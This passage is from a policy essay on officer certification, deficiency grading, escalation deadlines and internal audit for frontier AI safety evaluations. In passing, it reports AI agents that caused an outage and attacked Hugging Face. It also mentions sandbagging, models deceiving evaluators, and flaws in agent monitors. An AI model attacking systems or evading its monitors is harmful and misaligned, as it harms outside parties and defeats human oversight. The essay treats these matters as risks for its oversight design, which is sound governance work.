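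At the first level, auditors take most of the company's written statements on trust, so a false certificate could also make the audit wrong. At the second, they can check the certificate against the records. Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. An auditor may approve a public product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined, or the company may switch on a new tool the week after the audit. An officer's certificate could mislead in the same ways, so it should list the models it covers, including internal ones, and lapse when the company makes a material change.

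### What a signature would achieve

An officer who has to sign is more likely to ask questions first. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and relied less on automation. But a busy officer may ask only the questions needed to fill in the form, and researchers have not been able to separate the effect of accounting certificates from that of audits. SB 1047 included a sensible remedy for perfunctory checking, which would have required the officer to describe what they had read and whom they had relied on.

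A signature also identifies who is responsible. It would be useful even at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the chief executive already makes or shares the final decision, because a chief executive can approve a release without stating what staff told them about the tests. A signed certificate would give the board, a regulator or a court a dated statement to compare with the logs.

Certification can make it harder for officers to claim they didn't know about a problem, provided they also certify the system that brings failed tests and staff objections to them, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for accounting controls.

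### The risks of requiring one

Many people would read an officer's signature as a promise that the model is safe. Lam and colleagues describe a related danger, the "regress of mistrust", in which an audit moves the burden of trust from the company to its auditors, who then need auditing. A disclaimer would help careful readers but not those who see only a headline. A better rule would bar companies from presenting the certificate as a finding of safety and require the list of known objections to appear beside the signature.

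Lawyers could also draft a certificate so vague that it could hardly be false, such as one stating that "testing was appropriate in light of the risks". The SEC avoided this by prescribing the exact words that officers sign. Prescribed wording about particular AI tests would soon be out of date, but a regulator could leave the choice of tests open and prescribe what the officer must report, such as the equipment, the number of runs and the excluded results.

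A company might make its head of safety sign for a launch that she had no power to delay. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a similar risk for the staff they would audit, using Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for holding a person accountable for a system they can't control. They would make the team responsible as a group and forbid punishing individuals for a poor audit. This doesn't suit officer certification, where personal responsibility is the purpose. The chief executive should sign for the release decision, and the head of safety only for the testing, with a right to attach her objections. New York's cybersecurity rule already requires signatures from both the top executive and the security chief.

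Certification could reduce testing, because an officer who must report bad results may prefer not to commission the test. Suppose staff propose a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices grow a virus, and the company decides that its existing written quiz is enough. The officer could then truthfully certify the quiz results without mentioning the proposed study. The certificate should therefore list the tests that staff proposed and the company declined, with reasons, and outside assessors should be free to run their own. Neither measure would help with a danger that nobody had thought of, and staff might learn not to propose expensive tests, so certification seems worth having only alongside some minimum testing that the company can't choose for itself.

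### A Sarbanes-Oxley for AI?

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes adapting the whole Sarbanes-Oxley scheme to AI companies, including personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It argues that the conditions that produced the accounting scandals also exist at AI companies, which know more than outsiders, profit from favourable reports and don't have to have their claims verified. It would also require companies to disclose features that make chatbots seem human, and forbid them to avoid blame by treating an AI system as a legal person.

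The paper is a preprint posted in February on Zenodo, a public repository that doesn't peer-review what it hosts. It argues for a law but doesn't test whether the law would work. Its account of incentives fits the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI well. Its comparison with accounting is weaker on criteria, because accountants already had standards and a control framework in 2002, while AI testers have no agreed equivalent. Much of its case for urgency rests on suicides and psychosis linked to chatbots. These harms are serious, but they require different tests from those for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

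### What an officer could sign now

| Assertion | Evidence the officer needs | Can an officer sign it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The reported results are true and complete | Logs of every run, the settings, excluded results and the treatment of cheating | Yes |
| Staff followed the written procedure | Specific rules, dated reports and minutes | Yes, where the rules are specific |
| Staff understand the AI-written work they approved | Random comprehension audits | Not yet, because no frontier developer has tried them |
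| The officer has disclosed every serious objection they know of | A record of objections and declined tests, and the officer's own inquiries | Yes |
| The tests would have revealed a dangerous model | Shared standards, harder tests and a way to detect sandbagging | Only as an opinion, with reasons and known gaps |
| The model is safe | No test can supply it | No |
| The officer accepts the remaining risk | The risk assessment and the officer's own decision | Yes |

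## Grading and escalating deficiencies in AI safety evaluation

An officer can truthfully certify that they have disclosed every serious objection they know of, but the certification means little if objections never reach the officer. The table compares how problems are reported in each case.

| Case | Who signs | What they assert | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
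| Sarbanes-Oxley | Chief executive and finance chief | The report is accurate and they have evaluated the controls | A significant deficiency or material weakness | Audit committee and auditor; investors too for a material weakness | Next quarterly or annual report | Up to $5 million and 20 years for a willfully false certificate |
| New York cybersecurity rule | Top executive and security chief | Material compliance last year, or a list of failures | A serious incident; weaknesses wait for the yearly filing | The state's financial regulator | 72 hours; 15 April | Fines on the company |
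| Nuclear Part 21 | Nobody until a defect appears | Details of the defect | A defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 60 days to evaluate, 5 working days to tell the officer, 2 days to notify | Up to $372,240 per violation for an officer who knowingly fails to report |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Nothing | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in danger | Up to $1 million per violation, on the company |
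| EU Code of Practice | Nobody | Nothing | A serious incident, or news that undermines the case for release | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days; for the case for release, a "reasonable" time plus 5 business days | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| FRONTIER bill | The outside verifier's lead partner | The assessment is accurate and complete | Any failure, deficiency or material weakness the verifier finds | Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer | At least every 6 months; 7 days if earlier findings no longer hold | Up to $1 million per violation per day, on the developer |
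| White House Accord | Nobody | Nothing | Problems that staff or auditors find | A board committee | None | None |
| Anthropic's policy | Nobody, though two officers approve | Nothing | A confirmed breach with a "material safety risk" | The board | "Promptly" | None in the policy |
| OpenAI's framework | Nobody, though the chief executive or a delegate decides | Nothing | An employee's concern | The company, which investigates | None | None in the framework |

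Only the nuclear rule limits, in days, every step between an employee's discovery of a dangerous flaw and the call to the government.

The nuclear deadlines are too slow for AI, though. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A developer that took 60 days to evaluate a flawed test could be more than halfway to its next model before it knew whether the flaw mattered.

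Accounting has the better severity scale because each of its three grades is reported to a different audience, whereas a nuclear supplier decides only whether something is a defect.

The accountants' way of measuring a deficiency's size is harder to copy. An auditor can compare the largest possible error with a company's profit, but a safety test has no equivalent of profit. A flaw in the test is better judged by whether it could have hidden that a model had crossed one of the test's thresholds.

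### Three grades for an evaluation process

In the adapted grades, a wrong decision about a model takes the place of a material misstatement in the accounts.

| Grade | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A check is missing, badly designed or not working as designed | A reviewer approves a correct test log but forgets to date it |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for the directors who oversee safety to hear about | Staff lose the settings for one of several cyberattack tests and can't repeat it |
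| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the company will wrongly train a model further, use it internally or release it, and that nobody will prevent or catch the mistake in time | Nobody checks whether the model had its tools during the only cyberattack test |

For this purpose, a decision is wrong if the company's own rules would have required a different one if decision-makers had seen complete and valid evidence. Under this definition, nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, which may be impossible, or wait for it to hurt someone.

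The definition has a weakness because a company with loose rules would rarely make a wrong decision under them. The rules should therefore also count as deficient if the tests they prescribe could not reveal a danger named in the company's framework. For example, a company that lists biological weapons as a danger but tests for them only with single questions has a deficiency in design, even if staff run every test perfectly.

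How early staff must catch a deficiency depends on the decision. A company can withdraw a model it offers through its own servers, but Schuett points out that it can't take back one whose weights it has published. Training and internal use can cause harm before any release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so staff have to catch a flaw in a test environment before they start the test.

"Reasonable possibility" is vague in a field with so little history. A practical substitute is to treat the possibility as reasonable if a competent reviewer who knew about the flaw could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

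Lists of example deficiencies help people grade consistently. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer publishes a list for accounting that includes a large payment made without its second authorisation and a failure to get accurate figures from remote offices in time. Similar deficiencies at an AI developer could include a release that skipped its second reviewer or a contractor that sent incomplete test logs.

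The PCAOB's four signs of a material weakness can serve as a model:

- a senior officer hid or altered a test result, however minor;
- the company had to restrict or withdraw a model because the evidence for approving it was wrong;
- an outside assessor found a flaw that changed a result and that the company's own checks would have missed;
- the board committee did not receive the evidence it needed, or never questioned it.

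AI testing needs at least two more indicators of a deficiency. One is a change to a test or threshold made without independent review after staff have seen the score. The other is a released model that differs from the one staff tested. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors compare the two versions cryptographically, which would show whether even a single weight had changed.

### An invented example: 36 tasks out of 100

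Suppose a company tests a model on 100 cyberattack tasks and has decided in advance that a score of 50 per cent will count as a warning. The model passes 36, and the safety committee hears that the score is well below the warning level. A tester then finds that some tasks ran without the tools the written procedure requires, and that the model failed all of them.

| | 30 tasks without tools | 5 tasks without tools |
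|---|---|---|
| Score as reported | 36 of 100, or 36% | 36 of 100, or 36% |
| Score on valid tasks | 36 of 70, or 51% | 36 of 95, or 38% |
| Highest possible score if staff rerun the spoiled tasks | 66 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| 95% confidence interval for the valid score | About 40% to 63% | About 29% to 48% |
| Grade | Material weakness | Significant deficiency, or worse |

With the 30 spoiled tasks excluded, the model scores just above the warning level, and the committee was about to decide on a figure 15 points too low. The corrected score doesn't prove that the model has passed that level. Even if the 70 valid tasks are a random sample of similar tasks that staff could have written, the model's true success rate might be anywhere from about 40 to 63 per cent. But the evidence doesn't support the company's statement to its committee that the model was clearly below 50 per cent.

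If the spoiled tasks are about as hard as the others, the model would need to pass 14 of the 30 in a rerun to reach 50. Its record on the valid tasks suggests roughly a 70 per cent chance of that. If the spoiled tasks are the hardest ones, the chance is lower, because 51 per cent then overstates what the model can do. Staff can find out by rerunning the 30 tasks with the tools switched on.

The rerun determines what happens to the model, but it doesn't change the deficiency's grade. Suppose the model passes only 6 of the 30, for a corrected score of 42. The committee can use that score, but the company still had a material weakness, because nothing in its process would have stopped a wrong decision if the model had done better.

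With five spoiled tasks, the model could not have scored more than 41 even if it had passed all of them. The warning level was out of reach, so the flaw could not have changed the decision. (A score of 41 has a confidence interval of about 32 to 51 per cent, which just includes the warning level. A company that wanted to be sure a model's true ability was below 50 would have to investigate a score like that even without any fault in the testing.)

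The smaller fault may still be a significant deficiency because nobody noticed when the tools failed, and the same fault could spoil 30 tasks in the next test. The safety lead therefore has to ask what limited the damage to five tasks. If the software stops a test once ten tasks have lost their tools, the hidden score could not have exceeded 46, and "significant deficiency" is the right grade. If only luck kept the number down, there is a good case for calling the fault a material weakness.

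Such a limit has to be precise enough for the model's score. A cap of ten spoiled tasks is precise enough when a model scores 36 but not when it scores 45, because five spoiled tasks are then enough to hide that the model reached the warning level.

### From the evaluator to the regulator

No law sets a timetable for escalating a finding like this within a company. The timetable proposed here counts calendar days from when the evaluator first writes the problem down in any form, including a chat message. This is meant to keep warnings from getting lost in memos, as Babcock & Wilcox's did.

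| Who | What they do | Possible material weakness | Significant deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Records the flaw, with a copy to internal audit | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Safety lead | Gives a provisional grade and starts any reruns | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| Officer who decides about the model | Stops any decision or activity that relies on the result | Day 3 | Day 7 |
| Internal audit | Checks the grade, and can raise it | Day 5 | Day 14 |
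| Board committee | Hears from internal audit and can halt the model | Day 5 | Day 30 |
| Outside auditor | Hears at the same time as the committee | Day 5 | Day 30 |
| Regulator | Receives a short notice if the model is already in use, then a full report by day 30 | Day 7 | Yearly summary |

The safety lead and internal audit hear about a finding first because the safety lead can rerun the tasks and internal audit's copy makes the finding hard to hide. Telling the regulator on day 0 would protect better against a cover-up, but staff might then record fewer doubts, and officials would receive many doubts that a rerun could have settled within a day.

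Anthropic's review of its practice environments suggests that AI testing may produce many minor faults. Staff should therefore grade faults with a common cause together, so that the directors do not receive hundreds of notices.

Telling an officer on day 3 may be too slow when a model is acting in the world. OpenAI's agents caused an outage in early July, days before they attacked Hugging Face. Even if someone had recorded the outage as a possible material weakness, the board committee might have learned of it only as the attack started. So the staff running a test need the power to stop it without waiting for a grade. If outsiders are in danger, the company should warn them and the authorities within 24 hours, even if the internal review is unfinished.

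For now, the last step has a legal basis only in Europe, where a company may have to correct its Model Report. In the United States, reporting would be voluntary, and no federal or state office has a duty to act on a notice about a flawed test. The FRONTIER bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would stop states from adding their own auditing and disclosure duties. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Representative Trahan published a summary on 19 November of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws. If the final text matches the summary, a state could require both an officer's certificate and deadlines like these.

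### When an officer is involved

Suppose the tester finds that the tools failed because the head of research had told staff to switch them off, so that the model would stay under the warning level. The normal escalation route would take this evidence to the head of research's colleagues, and perhaps to her.

A tester who accuses an executive should be able to go straight to the head of internal audit and the chair of the board committee. The executive should then lose any say over the deficiency's grade, the investigation and the tester's job. Anthropic's policy and California's law already provide for complaints about senior people, but neither stops an accused executive from influencing the investigation informally. The committee should therefore hire its own outside lawyers, as audit committees can.

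If the committee does nothing, an AI developer's outside auditor could have a duty to notify the regulator, like the duty financial auditors have when they find illegal acts. The outside auditor would have to do so by the end of the next business day if the committee has not stopped the decision or given written reasons within five days of hearing from internal audit. A developer would have to agree to this duty in the auditor's contract, or a legislature would have to require it.

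A false accusation could delay a company by weeks, and the bypass makes false accusations easier to bring. The delay is shorter if staff can rerun the test while the committee investigates. The model's score doesn't depend on who ordered the tools turned off, so the company could release the model on valid evidence before deciding what to do about the officer.

### Release pressure

An officer who wants to launch next week has a reason to classify a material weakness as a significant deficiency. The Magnum Hunter case suggests that the same temptation exists in accounting.

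The safety lead who sets the provisional grade should not have a bonus that depends on the launch. A provisional material weakness should stop the launch automatically, and only the board committee should be able to lift the stop before staff have corrected the result. If the officer's view differs from the safety lead's, the company should record it.

Under the proposed timetable, an employee can't stop a launch just by raising a concern. The safety lead has two days to grade the concern, and if she grades it below a material weakness, the launch can go ahead while internal audit checks her reasoning. This addresses companies' reasonable objection that one nervous employee could hold up a product while competitors ship theirs. OpenAI lets its leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group for a similar reason.

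Real reviews can take much longer than two days. Schuett notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an internal audit team would probably have found flaws that might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

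### Secrets and dangerous details

A full account of a flawed test may reveal how to get dangerous help out of a model, or how the company trains it. Everyone on the escalation route needs to know that the flaw exists, its provisional grade, which models it affects and when it was discovered, but far fewer people need the sensitive details. A company can therefore write a short notice for everyone on the route and put those details in a restricted annex for people with a reason to read it.

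Secrecy limits what an outside auditor can conclude. Gomez and colleagues sort the information that auditors need into four kinds: how the company is organised, its procedures, how staff work in practice, and technical material such as logs and weights. Without the last two, an auditor can confirm that a sensible rule exists but can't tell whether anyone follows it. In the invented example, the written procedure required the model to have tools, and an auditor could have learned that it didn't have them only from the logs or a frank conversation with the tester.

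Companies can give auditors limited access to sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues describe clean rooms, where auditors can examine material but can't copy it, and access that expires or allows a limited number of queries. OpenAI gave Apollo Research this kind of limited access to the hidden reasoning of two models. If a company still withholds technical evidence, the auditor should state that the opinion gives only limited assurance and explain why.

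Some findings are too dangerous to report through the usual channels. If the rerun shows that the model can break into a widely used system, the government may need to know before the outside auditor does. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Representative Josh Gottheimer's argument that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a covered model before release, with a possible 30-day extension.

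Security would also be a convenient excuse for hiding an embarrassing test. Whoever restricts access to a finding should have to log the reason and tell the chair of the board committee that the finding exists. The restriction should expire unless somebody renews it. If the flaw is in a monitor that watches AI agents, staff should keep descriptions of it off any system those agents can read.

### What an internal audit team would do

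Much of this route depends on internal audit. The board needs it because outside directors work part-time and rely on executives for their information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. When a chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, the head of internal audit can tell the directors how far to trust that report.

Schuett gives examples of what auditors could do about safety tests:

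- question how staff choose which tests to run, and ask industry bodies what other developers test for;
- use early results to predict later ones, to see how well the tests generalise;
- sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations;
- test whether a model can deceive the people evaluating it, if the auditors have the expertise.

Gomez and colleagues turn the idea into a plan. Auditors would first rank the company's risks, then trace how each could lead to harm and identify the controls along the way. The board would approve a yearly audit schedule based on the ranking. In an illustrative schedule, the auditors spend 100 days on the company's cyberattack evaluations, 100 on the filters that block harmful answers, and 80 on its response to incidents. To audit the cyberattack evaluations, they would need the test methods, the model's results, the rules for acting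 on those results, and interviews with the evaluators. The interviews would give a tester who had noticed missing tools a clear chance to say so.

A 100-day audit is too slow to inform a decision about releasing a model next week. Gomez and colleagues also describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and reach more limited conclusions, but these are also too slow. On day 5, internal audit can only check the provisional grade against the logs. Its longer audits would look for faults that nobody reported.

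Audits can look at the model, the systems around it, or how the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest because committees change more slowly than models. One proposed check is to look for decisions that the safety framework stopped or changed. But these audits can miss practical failures. Equifax, the credit-reporting company that lost customers' data in a 2017 breach, had risk registers and written policies, yet it failed to patch a vulnerability it knew about.

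It is difficult for an internal audit team to be independent of the company that employs it. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. Engineers who join the team may also audit tests they helped to design, so they need to stay away from their old work for a time. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. This lets the company keep its most sensitive material in-house while outsiders take part in the most important reviews. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

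The internal teams that six companies promised under the White House Accord could become internal audit functions if they report to the board and leave testing and repairs to others.

### Scarce auditors and reluctant witnesses

Schuett found few people who understand both auditing and frontier AI. He suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing, since neither group can do the job alone. Outside firms face the same shortage. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme with different levels and specialities, and a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

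*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is based on the view that no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Under its plan, government examiners would do all the checking at first. Once a senior official certified that enough accredited firms existed, the government and a firm chosen by the developer would both check each type of risk. In a final phase, two firms would do the checking, and the government would pick one of them. The government would always do some examinations itself, and it alone would judge whether a developer's framework is good enough.

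That last restriction fits the evidence on certificates. A private firm can check whether staff followed a written rule, but it has a commercial reason to be generous when judging whether the rule is any good. A bill in the New York State Senate would have private verifiers report every year on whether large developers comply with their own frameworks, which is the easier of the two jobs. ARI's plan is weakest on hiring, since even the nuclear regulator inspects few suppliers.

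None of these auditors would find much unless people were willing to talk to them. Schuett suggests that internal audit could also receive whistleblowers' complaints, though this isn't one of its usual tasks. An engineer might trust the audit team more than her own managers, and sensitive details would stay inside the company. This works only while management has not gained control of the team, so staff also need a way to report problems outside the company. Under ARI's plan, the law would protect employees who disclose violations, and a disclosure could trigger a government examination.

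Contractors need the same protection, because the person most likely to notice that a test ran without its tools may not be an employee of the developer.
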